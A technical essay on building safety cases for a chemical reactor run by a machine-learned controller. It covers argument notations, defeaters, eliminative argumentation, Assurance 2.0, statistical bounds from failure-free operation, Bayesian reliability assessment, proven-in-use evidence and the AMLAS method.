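Splitting the argument by hazard keeps it close to the harm people care about, but depends on a list of hazards that nobody can prove complete. Splitting by component suits a project with several suppliers, since each can argue for its own equipment, but it deals poorly with accidents in which every component works as designed. Splitting by operating mode is useful for a learned controller because its training may include plenty of normal running and very few start-ups. Large safety cases usually combine several of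 these. Kelly's example, the control logic of an industrial press, has one line of argument that the logic satisfies all its safety requirements and another that it is free of all identified software hazards. The word "identified" limits the second line to hazards the analysts thought of.

Engineers easily overlook interactions when a system has backups. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, consider a system that is meant to be safe if either of two subsystems works. Beyond showing that at least one will work, they require three sub-claims: that the system is safe with only the first working, with only the second working, and with both working, because two working subsystems can interfere with each other. On the reactor, the shutdown might correctly stop the feed, and the learned controller, detecting no feed, might then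 cut the cooling water while leftover material in the vessel is still reacting. Programs that share a processor raise the same problem. Bishop and colleagues point out that even a program with no safety role can interfere with one that has a safety role.

Many safety arguments share a structure, so engineers save them as patterns. A GSN pattern has placeholders for details such as the name of the hazard, and symbols for branches that are optional or repeated. It should come with notes on when it applies and what work remains after using it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues wrote templates for autonomous systems with machine-learned parts, and intended them to support the user's own thinking rather than to be filled in like forms. The risk is that a team copies the claims without doing that thinking. Millet, Diemert and colleagues observe that published examples often rely on generic claims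 such as "All hazards have been identified" and differ considerably from full industrial arguments.

### A short argument for the reactor

The list below presents the reactor's argument in a mix of the two notations. Each item supports or qualifies the one it sits under.

- Claim 1 (the top claim): Under the stated conditions, the frequency of a runaway is no more than 5 in a million per year, and no further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable.
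  - Context: This version of the learned controller, the usual product, the shutdown and relief valve in service, and the listed limits on feed and cooling water.
  - Assumption: The team has found every way in which the reactor can run away.
  - Claim 2: The frequency of a runaway is no more than 5 in a million per year.
    - Argument: Multiply the frequency of demands by the chance that the shutdown fails and the chance that the relief valve fails, which gives 0.1 × 0.005 × 0.01.
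    - Assumption: Within the listed limits, only controller failures cause demands.
    - Side claim: The controller, the shutdown and the relief valve fail independently.
      - Evidence: Drawings that show separate sensors, wiring and power supplies.
    - Claim 3: The controller causes no more than 0.1 demands per year.
      - Evidence: Results of tests on a simulated reactor.
    - Claim 4: The shutdown's PFD is no more than 0.005.
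      - Assumption: The plant tests the shutdown every year, on time.
      - Evidence: A calculation from the failure rate and test interval, which gives 0.0044.
    - Claim 5: The relief valve fails no more than 1 time in 100.
      - Evidence: Test records for valves of this type in similar service.
  - Claim 6: No further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable. (Undeveloped.)

### Three defeaters and their repairs

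A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) sorts defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, an undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, and an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference. Other writers define these categories slightly differently.

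Suppose the assessor asks for a test in which deposits partly block the cooling line, but the cooling water stays within its listed limits. In the simulator, the learned controller lets the temperature climb until the shutdown trips. Plant records show that lines become blocked like this more often than once in ten years. This rebuts Claim 3, because the controller would cause more than 0.1 demands per year. The operator could repair the argument by excluding blocked lines from the operating domain, but the plant would then need a way to detect a blockage and switch to another controller. Instead, the supplier retrains the controller on data that includes blocked lines, and the retrained controller passes the test.

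The retraining produces a second defeater. Most of the test results under Claim 3, even if accurate, are for the old parameters, which the plant will never use, and a network that has learned to handle blocked lines may have become worse at something else. To repair this, the team has to repeat the full set of tests, not just the one that failed, and show that the parameters it tested are the ones installed on the plant.

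The third defeater undercuts the multiplication under Claim 2. The controller and the shutdown have separate temperature sensors, but the same technician calibrates both with the same reference thermometer. If the thermometer is wrong, both sensors may read too low. The controller will then let the reactor overheat, and the shutdown will trip too late or not at all, leaving only the relief valve.

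The argument has very little room for this, because the calculated frequency of a runaway is only 0.6 in a million per year below the limit. Since the relief valve fails 1 time in 100, a fault that defeats both the controller and the shutdown could occur no more than 60 times in a million years, or about once in 17,000 years. Nobody could credibly claim that a yearly calibration goes wrong so rarely. The operator therefore arranges for different people to calibrate the two sensors, on different dates and with different instruments. The repaired parts of the argument look like this:

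- Side claim: The controller, the shutdown and the relief valve fail independently.
  - Evidence: Drawings that show separate sensors, wiring and power supplies.
  - Evidence: Calibration procedures and records that show different staff, dates and reference instruments for the two sensors.
- Claim 3: The controller causes no more than 0.1 demands per year.
  - Claim 3a: The retrained controller meets this limit in tests that include partly blocked cooling lines.
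    - Evidence: Results of the full set of tests, repeated after retraining.
  - Claim 3b: The installed parameters are the ones that the team tested.
    - Evidence: A comparison of digital fingerprints of the two files.
  - Side claim: The simulated reactor behaves enough like the real one for the test results to apply. (Undeveloped.)

All three defeaters turned out to be right, so the team had to change the controller, the evidence or the maintenance. If a defeater is wrong, the team refutes it. If it is right but the risk is small enough, the team can accept it as a residual risk and explain why. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping settled defeaters in the file as a commentary, so that a later assessor with the same doubt can find the answer.

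### Why most safety arguments are inductive

A step in the argument is deductive if the parent claim must be true when everything supporting it is true, and inductive if the support only makes the parent claim more likely. *CoDefeater* (2024), a paper on using language models to look for defeaters, describes assurance arguments as typically inductive.

The reactor argument has both deductive and inductive steps. If the three protections fail independently and Claims 3, 4 and 5 are true, Claim 2 follows by arithmetic. The step from simulator tests to Claim 3 is inductive, because the controller could pass every test and still mishandle a situation that nobody simulated. Arguments from a list of hazards are inductive unless somebody can show that the list is complete, and arguments from careful development are inductive because careful people make mistakes. Under the GSN standard, an author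 who draws arrows from a goal to its sub-goals asserts that the sub-goals are enough to establish it, but the arrows don't show whether that step is deductive or inductive.

### Eliminative argumentation

One response is to accept that the argument is inductive and build confidence by removing reasons to doubt it. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed this idea in *Eliminative Induction* at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. It goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In an eliminative argument, the author lists the defeaters of each claim (reasons to doubt it), answers them with evidence, then looks for defeaters of that evidence and of the inferences. Each line of argument ends when the author judges that no significant doubt remains or marks the doubt as residual.

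Diemert and colleagues apply this to the concern that a sorting routine has a defect. Code inspection and unit tests together give moderate confidence that it has none, and adding a formal proof would give high confidence. The safety case's author records these rules before all the evidence is available, so a reader can see what the missing proof would add.

The main purpose is to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. People who write a safety case generally expect to conclude that the system is safe. Diemert and colleagues quote the inquiry into the 2006 crash of a British Nimrod aircraft, which found that everybody involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway".

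*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) describes how the software company BlackBerry QNX adopted the method. Six earlier safety cases for the company's operating system had satisfied auditors up to SIL 3. In the case for its 2018 certification, the company looked for doubts instead and found more than twenty problems that the earlier cases had missed. For example, programmers had always confirmed that they published the results of an automatic code check when they submitted a change for review. When asked if they could think of a time when this had not happened, some said that people did not always repeat the check after revising the code during the review. Hobbs admits that ordinary audits could have found the paper's examples. The paper is also a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. The improvement may have come mostly from asking a better question,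 which a team could do without changing its notation.

*Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases* (Viger, Joyce and colleagues, 2025) measured the effort required for a larger system. Three engineers from the consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote an eliminative argument for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The argument took 91.9 days and had 506 nodes, although it concentrated on one of the two main hazards. The team found defeaters that were not detailed in its source documents, and CERN's experts confirmed all of these and added only a handful. The work cost very little compared with the roughly $200 million that the team estimates CERN spent on the protection system. The result is encouraging, but the consultancy specialises in such arguments and had audited parts of the same system years earlier. CERN's engineers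 may also have already known about some of the confirmed defeaters and dealt with them.

The central objection is that a list of doubts may be incomplete too. Diemert and colleagues concede that the team, instead of asking whether the sub-claims fully support the top claim, must now ask whether it has found all the doubts. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby describe a related logical problem. Suppose a blocked valve, a dead sensor or a faulty controller would each make the reactor unsafe. Ruling out all three shows that the reactor is safe only if nothing else could make it unsafe. The eliminative argument therefore needs the same side claim about completeness as an ordinary one.

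### Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 is a more demanding response. They want reasoning steps to be deductive where possible, and want the author to mark any step that is not and give it special attention. The author uses only the five CAE blocks and writes a side claim for anything that must be true for a step to work. In an early draft, a side claim can read "something missing here" to remind everybody that the step is unfinished.

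Bloomfield and Rushby's worked example begins with a report of random tests on a protection system. An engineer first argues straight from the report to a probability of failure on demand. Bloomfield and Rushby split this argument into two steps, the first from the report to the claim that the system passed N tests, and the second from that claim to the system's reliability. The second step needs a side claim that the statistical model is valid and that the engineer has applied it correctly. They also ask whether an unreliable system could have produced the same report. It could, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if the testers disregard failures along the way. The engineer must therefore claim that the system succeeded N times in succession with no other failures, and then check whether the records support this stronger claim.

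Assurance 2.0 applies the same test to all evidence. Evidence does little to support a claim if it would be about as likely even if the claim were false. For example, the reactor's old simulator results would be the same whether or not the retrained controller had a new fault.

Authors also have to search for defeaters and record them. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking a separate team to write a countercase, an argument that the top claim is false. An unresolved defeater makes the claim it points to unsupported, and the supporting software carries this status up to the top claim. The GSN standard, which added symbols for challenges in 2021, leaves experts to judge such effects.

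Finally, belief in the top claim must be "indefeasible", meaning that the team has dealt with every doubt it knows about and is confident that no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Small doubts can stay if somebody has examined and accepted them. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (2024) requires every branch of a finished argument to end in evidence, an assumption or an accepted residual risk.

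This takes a lot of work, because each decomposition needs a side claim and each side claim needs evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to advanced AI models, notes that a case is incomplete until the team has dismissed or accepted every potential defeater, so it proposes a way to decide which to tackle first. Bloomfield and Rushby hope to save effort with "theories", which are reusable arguments about a method such as static analysis. Experts review a theory once, and many projects then cite it. For a system with a lower SIL, Bloomfield and Rushby would accept weaker claims or less evidence, but they would not simply drop a sub-claim, because the step would then no longer be deductive.

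There are also reasons to doubt how much the extra rigour achieves. An author can make almost any step deductive by moving the uncertainty into a side claim. For example, the side claim "The simulator covers every condition the controller will meet" would make the step to Claim 3 much tighter, but nobody could prove that claim. Bloomfield and Rushby could fairly reply that writing the doubt down at least lets an assessor challenge it. Indefeasibility is harder to defend. They write that a case loses indefeasibility when there may be doubts that nobody knows about, which is surely true of any new technology. In practice, the standard depends on what the reviewers find credible. Boeing's assumption about pilots was in line with FAA guidance, so reviewers could easily have dismissed a doubt about it as not credible. The 2020 paper reports some success in training and research projects, but leaves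 proper evaluation to future work.

For the reactor, a sensible compromise would be to write the argument in its ordinary positive form, make the steps deductive where this takes little effort, and ask people who did not write it to find reasons it is wrong. A maintenance technician, for example, is more likely than a logician to notice the calibration problem.

### Arguing separately about confidence

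The reactor argument mixes two kinds of claim. Claim 4 is about the plant, while Claim 3b, that the team tested the installed parameters, is about whether the evidence can be trusted. Bishop and colleagues recommend separate trees for these, one arguing that the system behaves safely and the other covering the quality of the safety case, including whether the evidence is trustworthy and concerns the right version of the equipment. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* reports that the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, recommends submitting a separate confidence argument.

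For the reactor's simulator tests, the safety argument would state how often the controller caused a demand. The confidence argument would cover how well the simulator matches the real reactor, who chose the test conditions, and whether the testers reported every failure. Doubts about the two arguments call for different responses. Somebody had to change the controller after it mishandled a blocked cooling line. But when the test results turned out to describe the wrong parameters, the team needed better evidence, though the controller itself may have been safe.

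Separation also keeps the main argument readable, since every test report could otherwise add a long discussion of staff qualifications and software versions. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) goes further and describes separate arguments for risk, confidence and conformance. The reactor's conformance argument would show that the project had followed IEC 61511. An assessor could accept that the project complied with the standard and still reject the claim about runaways.

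A reader may study the safety argument and never open the separate confidence argument. Linking each important piece of evidence to the relevant part of the confidence argument makes this less likely. The confidence argument also rests on evidence that somebody could question, such as the records used to validate the simulator. Some engineers try to express the resulting confidence as a probability, but somebody still has to judge when the remaining doubts are small enough to stop questioning the evidence.

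## How much testing, proof and operating history can support

The safety argument for the reactor rests on test results, drawings, calculations and maintenance records. An assessor may accept all the reasoning built on this evidence and still doubt that the evidence is strong enough. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how directly they show how often a controller fails, starting with the most direct.

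| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past operation of the same version in the same use | An upper limit on the rate of failures from any cause | Conditions that have not come up yet, and failures nobody recorded |
| Testing | An upper limit on the failure rate under the test conditions | Whether the tests resemble real use |
| Hardware failure data | The rate of random hardware failures | All systematic failures |
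| Static analysis (examining code without running it) and formal proof | That the software cannot do a particular wrong thing | Whether the specification and the model of the plant are right |
| Records of a prescribed development process | That people took care to avoid and find faults | How many faults remain and how often they cause failures |

The ranking of testing, proof and operating history can change with the claim. A proof would be the best way to show that the shutdown logic always closes the feed valve when the temperature reading passes the limit, because no finite set of tests covers every sequence of readings.

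The shutdown's PFD of 0.0044 is based on hardware failure data. Such data works well for valves and sensors because they exist in large numbers and wear out in similar ways, but it is little help with a trained network, which does not wear out.

A formal proof is about a mathematical description of the software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the proof may contain a mistake, and that finding it reveals nothing about the true failure rate, which could be very low or very high. Better tools can reduce the risk of mistakes, but they can't help if the description doesn't match the real plant. For example, a flawless proof that the logic acts at the trip temperature is no use if that temperature is set too high. In their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011)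 complained that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. An assessor would need that figure to decide how far to trust a proof.

### What following the SIL 3 techniques shows

IEC 61508 recommends stricter development techniques for higher safety integrity levels (SILs), but a SIL 3 certificate for software shows only that the developers followed those techniques, not that anyone has measured the software's failure rate. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what developers could claim after following them.

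They suggest that this evidence instead supports a claim that the system has no dangerous faults, because the techniques are meant to prevent or remove faults and would leave no dangerous ones if they succeeded completely. Good process records might therefore justify 90% confidence that the shutdown's logic has no dangerous faults, but they wouldn't show how often the logic would fail if it did have any.

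According to IEC (2026), the third edition of the standard's software part distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the "systematic capability" that a component achieves. Systematic capability grades, from 1 to 4, how much confidence the component's design deserves. The change should discourage people from treating this grade as a failure rate, but it does not provide a failure rate.

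A developer could also point to a method's past results. If the method has succeeded in all n of its earlier uses, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12. Few developers have ten earlier products whose failure rates they know.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, tested the link between technique and result by reviewing the service records of control platforms whose software had been developed to SIL 3. The platforms ran for more than 1.6 billion hours with no evidence of a software common-cause failure, according to *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021), a draft from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association. NEI considers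 this conclusive evidence that certified equipment achieves its targets.

The record is impressive, but it supports a narrower conclusion than NEI draws. NEI mentions no comparison with platforms that met a lower standard, so the techniques may not explain the good result. The count also covers only faults that disabled several units together. A platform is general-purpose equipment on which each plant runs its own application software, and NEI extrapolates from the platform to that software. This would be especially risky for the reactor because the learned controller is the application.

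Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory examined two databases of events at nuclear plants. Their report, *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in June 2026, still describes robust reliability estimates for digital equipment as a challenge. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026) attributes the difficulty partly to limited operating experience and inconsistent classification of failures. According to another NRC document, some other industries nevertheless use reliability data for SIL-certified equipment directly in their risk calculations.

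### The zero-failure bound

Testing and operation can put an upper limit on a system's failure rate even if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a controller fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per year. The probability that it runs for t years without failing is e^(−λt), which is about 5% when λt is 3. If the controller has run for t years without a failure, either its failure rate is below 3/t or an event with a probability of at most about 5% has occurred. Engineers say that the rate is below 3/t at 95% confidence. Similarly, for equipment that acts on demand, the chance of failure per demand is below about 3/n at 95% confidence after n successes in a row.

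| Claim | Failure-free experience needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| The relief valve fails no more than 1 time in 100 | 300 tests |
| The shutdown's PFD is no more than 0.005 | 600 demands |
| The learned controller causes no more than 0.1 demands per year | 30 plant-years, or 3 years at ten identical plants |
| A function has fewer than 1 in 100 million dangerous failures per hour, the boundary between SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 300 million hours, or about 34,000 years |
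| Runaways occur no more than 5 times in a million years | 600,000 plant-years |

The first three are achievable, but the plant would have to simulate most of the demands on the shutdown system. At a rate of 0.1 real demands per year, 600 would take 6,000 years.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% confidence in the bound describes how likely the test was to expose a system that is too unreliable. It is not the probability that the rate is below the limit. To get that probability, an assessor has to start with some opinion about the rate.

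The test also rejects many good controllers. One that caused 0.05 demands per year, half the permitted rate, would have a 22% chance of completing 30 plant-years without a failure. For a 90% chance of passing, a controller would have to fail no more than about once in 285 years. The operator could plan a test that allows one failure, but would then need about 47 plant-years.

### What can invalidate the bound

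The calculation assumes that the system does not change. Strictly speaking, when the supplier retrained the reactor's controller to cope with blocked cooling lines, this reset the controller's count of failure-free hours to zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair could make a system.

The period of operation also has to be representative of future use. Thirty plant-years of steady running with a dozen start-ups would be weak evidence about a plant that starts up every week. An assessor may be able to give partial credit for experience in a different setting. In a numerical example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 1,000 failure-free driving scenarios in the old setting raise confidence about the new one from 0.844 to about 0.899. Further experience in the old setting adds very little.

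Ten plants provide ten times as much evidence as one only if their experience is independent. If all ten buy feed from the same supplier and take cooling water from the same river, they may all happen to avoid the same difficult conditions for three years. In the worst case, their 30 plant-years would count as only three, and the bound would be 1 demand per year instead of 0.1. Three years may also be too short for deposits to build up in the cooling jackets, however many plants take part.

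Test runs can also be too similar to one another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor's confidence can fall as successful runs accumulate. This can happen because a long series of successes is also what the assessor would see if each run more or less repeated the last.

Finally, somebody has to notice and record every failure. If the reactor's staff see the temperature climbing and take over by hand, the shutdown never trips and the log shows no demand. A vendor's talk at Emerson Exchange, a forum for users of industrial control equipment, advises plants to count operating hours from the date they began recording failures, not from installation. By the 3/t rule, EPRI's 1.6 billion hours imply an average rate of software common-cause failures below about 2 per billion hours, but only if the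 plants would have recognised and reported every one.

The records also need enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor in a driverless car that can fail by intervening needlessly or by failing to intervene. They show that if the records omit the type of failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. It can also be hard to tell whether a failure occurred. If the car brakes and there is no crash, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, so somebody has to work out what would have happened without it. The reactor's operator would have to do the same after every early manual takeover.

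### The 1993 arguments about ultra-high reliability

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the limit is not too strict. Their 1993 paper and another published that year argued that testing could not show that software met such a target.

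Littlewood and Strigini calculated how likely software is to keep working after a failure-free test. For an assessor who starts with no particular opinion, software that has run for a time t₀ without failing has a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving for a further time t. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

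An assessor who already has a good opinion of the software could manage with less testing, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that opinion. In one example, an assessor concludes after a 1,000-hour test that the software has an even chance of lasting a million hours. The assessor must have put the chance at almost 46% before the test.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long such a test would take. Their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this target would run for an average of more than a million years before failing. If 10,000 copies were tested at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear.

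Butler and Finelli then examined two ways to shorten the test. One is to fix each fault as it appears, plot how quickly the failure rate falls and extrapolate. They did this with data on six programs. For one program, the extrapolated failure rate reached the target after 23 fixes, but the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them lowers the failure rate less.

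Another approach is to have separate teams each write a version of the program, and to use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about 3 times in a trillion. But it is hard to show that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the versions would look independent, although they fail together around 1,000 times as often as independent versions would. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and had far more failures in common than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle correctly.

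The reactor's top claim has the same weakness. Testing could support each of the three figures the operator multiplies, but no feasible test can confirm that the three protections fail independently.

BMW used similar reasoning for a car that drives itself in motorway traffic jams. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with three sensors that trigger braking if at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. If they fail independently, the combined system misses about 1 pedestrian in 90,000. Establishing that figure by testing the whole system would take around 100 times as much data. But if the second sensor's misses always coincided with the third's, the system would miss about 1 in 500, and 1,000 encounters are too few to rule out substantial overlap.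 Werling and colleagues assume independence in this first analysis on the reasonable engineering grounds that the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar, but the test data does not establish it.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, it could reach their target in little more than a year of testing. Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini agreed in 2011 that very large simulated tests had become feasible. The main doubts about such tests are whether the simulation is realistic and whether the testers can reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

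Regulators have dealt with the problem in different ways. The aviation software guidance of the time set no numerical requirement for software errors, because its writers did not trust any method of estimating them. According to *Design for Validation*, the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft. British nuclear guidance instead limited how much a plant could rely on software, by never allowing a PFD better than 1 in 10,000 for software in a safety role. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, although another part states that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

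Littlewood and Strigini argued in 1993 that every kind of evidence can support a claim only up to a limit, which depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. In 2011 they rejected the common reading of the 1993 papers as proof that nobody can support a probability of failure on demand (PFD) better than 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for software.

### Combining tests with prior confidence

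Assessors usually know something about a system before it goes into service, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. The assessor first gives a probability to every possible failure rate. These starting probabilities are called the prior, and the assessor updates them as results come in. Where failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, but hardly anyone could honestly give a probability for every possible rate.

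Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs that the evidence can justify. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs leads to the least favourable conclusion.

Suppose the reactor's supplier designed the learned controller to cause no more than one demand in 1,000 years, which is 100 times better than the operator needs. Before the controller enters service, the assessor is 90% confident that it meets this goal. A theorem by Zhao and colleagues identifies the worst case, in which the controller's rate is exactly 0.001 per year if it meets the goal and just above the permitted 0.1 if it doesn't. A much worse controller would be less of a problem because it would soon cause demands that exposed the fault.

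The assessor's initial odds that the controller is good enough are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. A year without a failure is e^(0.1 − 0.001), or about 1.10, times as likely with the good controller as with the bad one, so each failure-free plant-year multiplies the odds by 1.10. Getting from 9 to 19 takes about 7.5 plant-years. If θ is the initial confidence, the general formula is:

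> plant-years needed = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) ÷ 0.099

| Initial confidence that the controller meets its design goal | Failure-free plant-years needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 |
| 50% | 30 |
| 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 7.5 |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for driverless cars. The distance they must drive without a fatality falls from 476 million miles at 10% initial confidence to 69 million at 90%. At 95% initial confidence, the reactor's controller would need no operating experience, because the assessor would already have the required confidence. Most of the argument is therefore about where the initial confidence comes from.

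Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial confidence on how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, have proved free of safety faults. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90% confidence would take eight successes out of eight. But showing that even one earlier controller caused no more than one demand in 1,000 years would take 3,000 failure-free plant-years. No supplier of learned controllers is likely to have that for one product, let alone eight. Zhao and colleagues also suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For the reactor, this would mostly justify confidence in the shutdown system, but the claim is about how often the controller makes a shutdown necessary. An initial confidence of 50% or less seems easier to defend, but at that level the Bayesian method needs no less evidence than the ordinary bound.

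A single failure can also undo most of the benefit. If the assessor cannot rule out that the controller's rate is as low as one demand in a million years, then with 90% initial confidence and one failure, the same theorem requires about 123 plant-years instead of 7.5. This is because, in the worst case, the assessor's confidence was in a nearly perfect controller, and the failure is strong evidence that the controller is not nearly perfect.

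Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that with some initial beliefs, no amount of successful operation can make up for one failure. They also compare their conservative method with the common practice of assuming at the start that every probability of failure on demand is equally likely. Three claims that each need 4,602 failure-free demands under that assumption need between about 39,000 and 52,000 under the conservative method.

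Zhao and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for judging whether the failure rate is below a limit may not be conservative for predicting the average failure rate. If it isn't, an assessor who reuses it will be too optimistic.

An operator can also start with a more modest claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while an aircraft might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests cannot support a claim about the aircraft's whole service life, but together with a careful development process, they might support one about a small fleet's first six months. Six months without a failure would then help to support a claim about the next six months and a larger fleet. Passengers on the early flights face more of the uncertainty, but there are fewer of them.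 The reactor's operator could similarly install the controller at one plant before the other nine.

### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508 lets a team justify an existing component by its service record instead of its development records. Engineers call such a component "proven in use". This is useful for good equipment that predates the standard or whose maker never followed it. It is also open to abuse, because a supplier can easily present thousands of sales and few complaints as a reliability figure.

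The amount of operating history needed depends heavily on the confidence level. The Emerson Exchange talk says engineers are expected to calculate failure rates from field data at 70% confidence. At that level, the zero-failure bound is 1.2/t instead of 3/t, and the reactor's controller would need 12 plant-years instead of 30. The talk also says that data collection in the process industry is still immature, so the failure count may be too low.

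According to IEC (2026), the annex on proven in use in Part 7 of IEC 61508 has new wording, explanations and examples in the third edition. Part 7 is an overview of techniques, so the annex mainly helps people make a proven-in-use argument properly. Part 3, which covers software, incorporates a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends it to the two highest grades of systematic capability. Voting on both parts closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC had not yet published them.

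Suppose the operator needs 30 failure-free plant-years and the learned controller's supplier offers 40 from other sites. If that record covers four successive versions, the current one may have only ten plant-years, which would support a rate below 0.3 demands per year rather than below 0.1. The operator would also have to find out whether the other sites make the same product, and whether anybody there recorded the times when staff took over by hand.

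Cooling upsets may be a better thing to count than total hours, since most hours are uneventful. If the reactor has ten upsets a year, the controller can mishandle no more than 1 in 100 of them without exceeding 0.1 demands per year. To support that at 95% confidence, the operator needs a record of 300 upsets, all handled correctly. These would take the same 30 plant-years to occur naturally, but engineers can create upsets in a simulator or under supervision on the plant, as long as they resemble those the reactor will meet.

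## Arguing that a learned controller meets its safety requirements

With the reactor's old controller, an engineer could take a requirement, find the lines of code that implement it, and find the test that exercises those lines. This can't be done with a learned controller, because its behaviour comes from thousands of trained parameters and no group of them corresponds to a particular requirement. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence* (TR 5469, 2024) notes that developers of such functions rely less on a specification and more on observed data. If the data omit an important case, no document will reveal the omission.

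Average accuracy is a poor substitute for a specification. Suppose the controller makes one decision a minute, or 525,600 a year, and the reactor spends only ten of those minutes in a dangerous state. A controller that was wrong only in those ten minutes would still be right more than 99.998% of the time. More data can even make the problem worse. ISO/IEC warns that repeated common observations can steer a model away from rare but real behaviour.

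A good test score is therefore not enough on its own to support claim 3 in the reactor's argument, that the controller causes no more than 0.1 demands per year. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for building this part of a safety case.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS divides the work into six stages and provides a GSN pattern for each. If the team finds a problem at one stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

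| Stage | Claim | Main evidence | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The learned component meets the safety requirements that the wider system places on it | Hazard analysis and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component's role | The team relies on a person or backup that cannot do what the team expects |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model capture the system's requirements | Expert review, and simulation of a system that meets them | The chosen measure has little to do with the hazard |
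| 3. Data | The data for development, testing and verification are sufficient | Data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks on the result | Rare combinations of conditions are missing |
| 4. Model learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way, and it passes the developers' own tests | A development log and internal test results | The model fits its training data closely and does badly on anything else |
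| 5. Verification | The model meets each requirement on inputs that the developers never used | Independent tests, formal proofs or both | The developers have seen the test cases |
| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the real system | Tests of the whole system and a log of erroneous behaviour | The real sensors, computer or plant differ from those the developers assumed |

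At the scoping stage, the requirement should not mention machine-learning measures. For the reactor, it is the limit of 0.1 demands per year. AMLAS lets a team set a weaker requirement for the learned component when conventional equipment does part of the work, which is why the separate shutdown matters so much here. The team should be more careful about relying on people than on equipment, because an operator who has watched a controller work well for months may stop questioning it.

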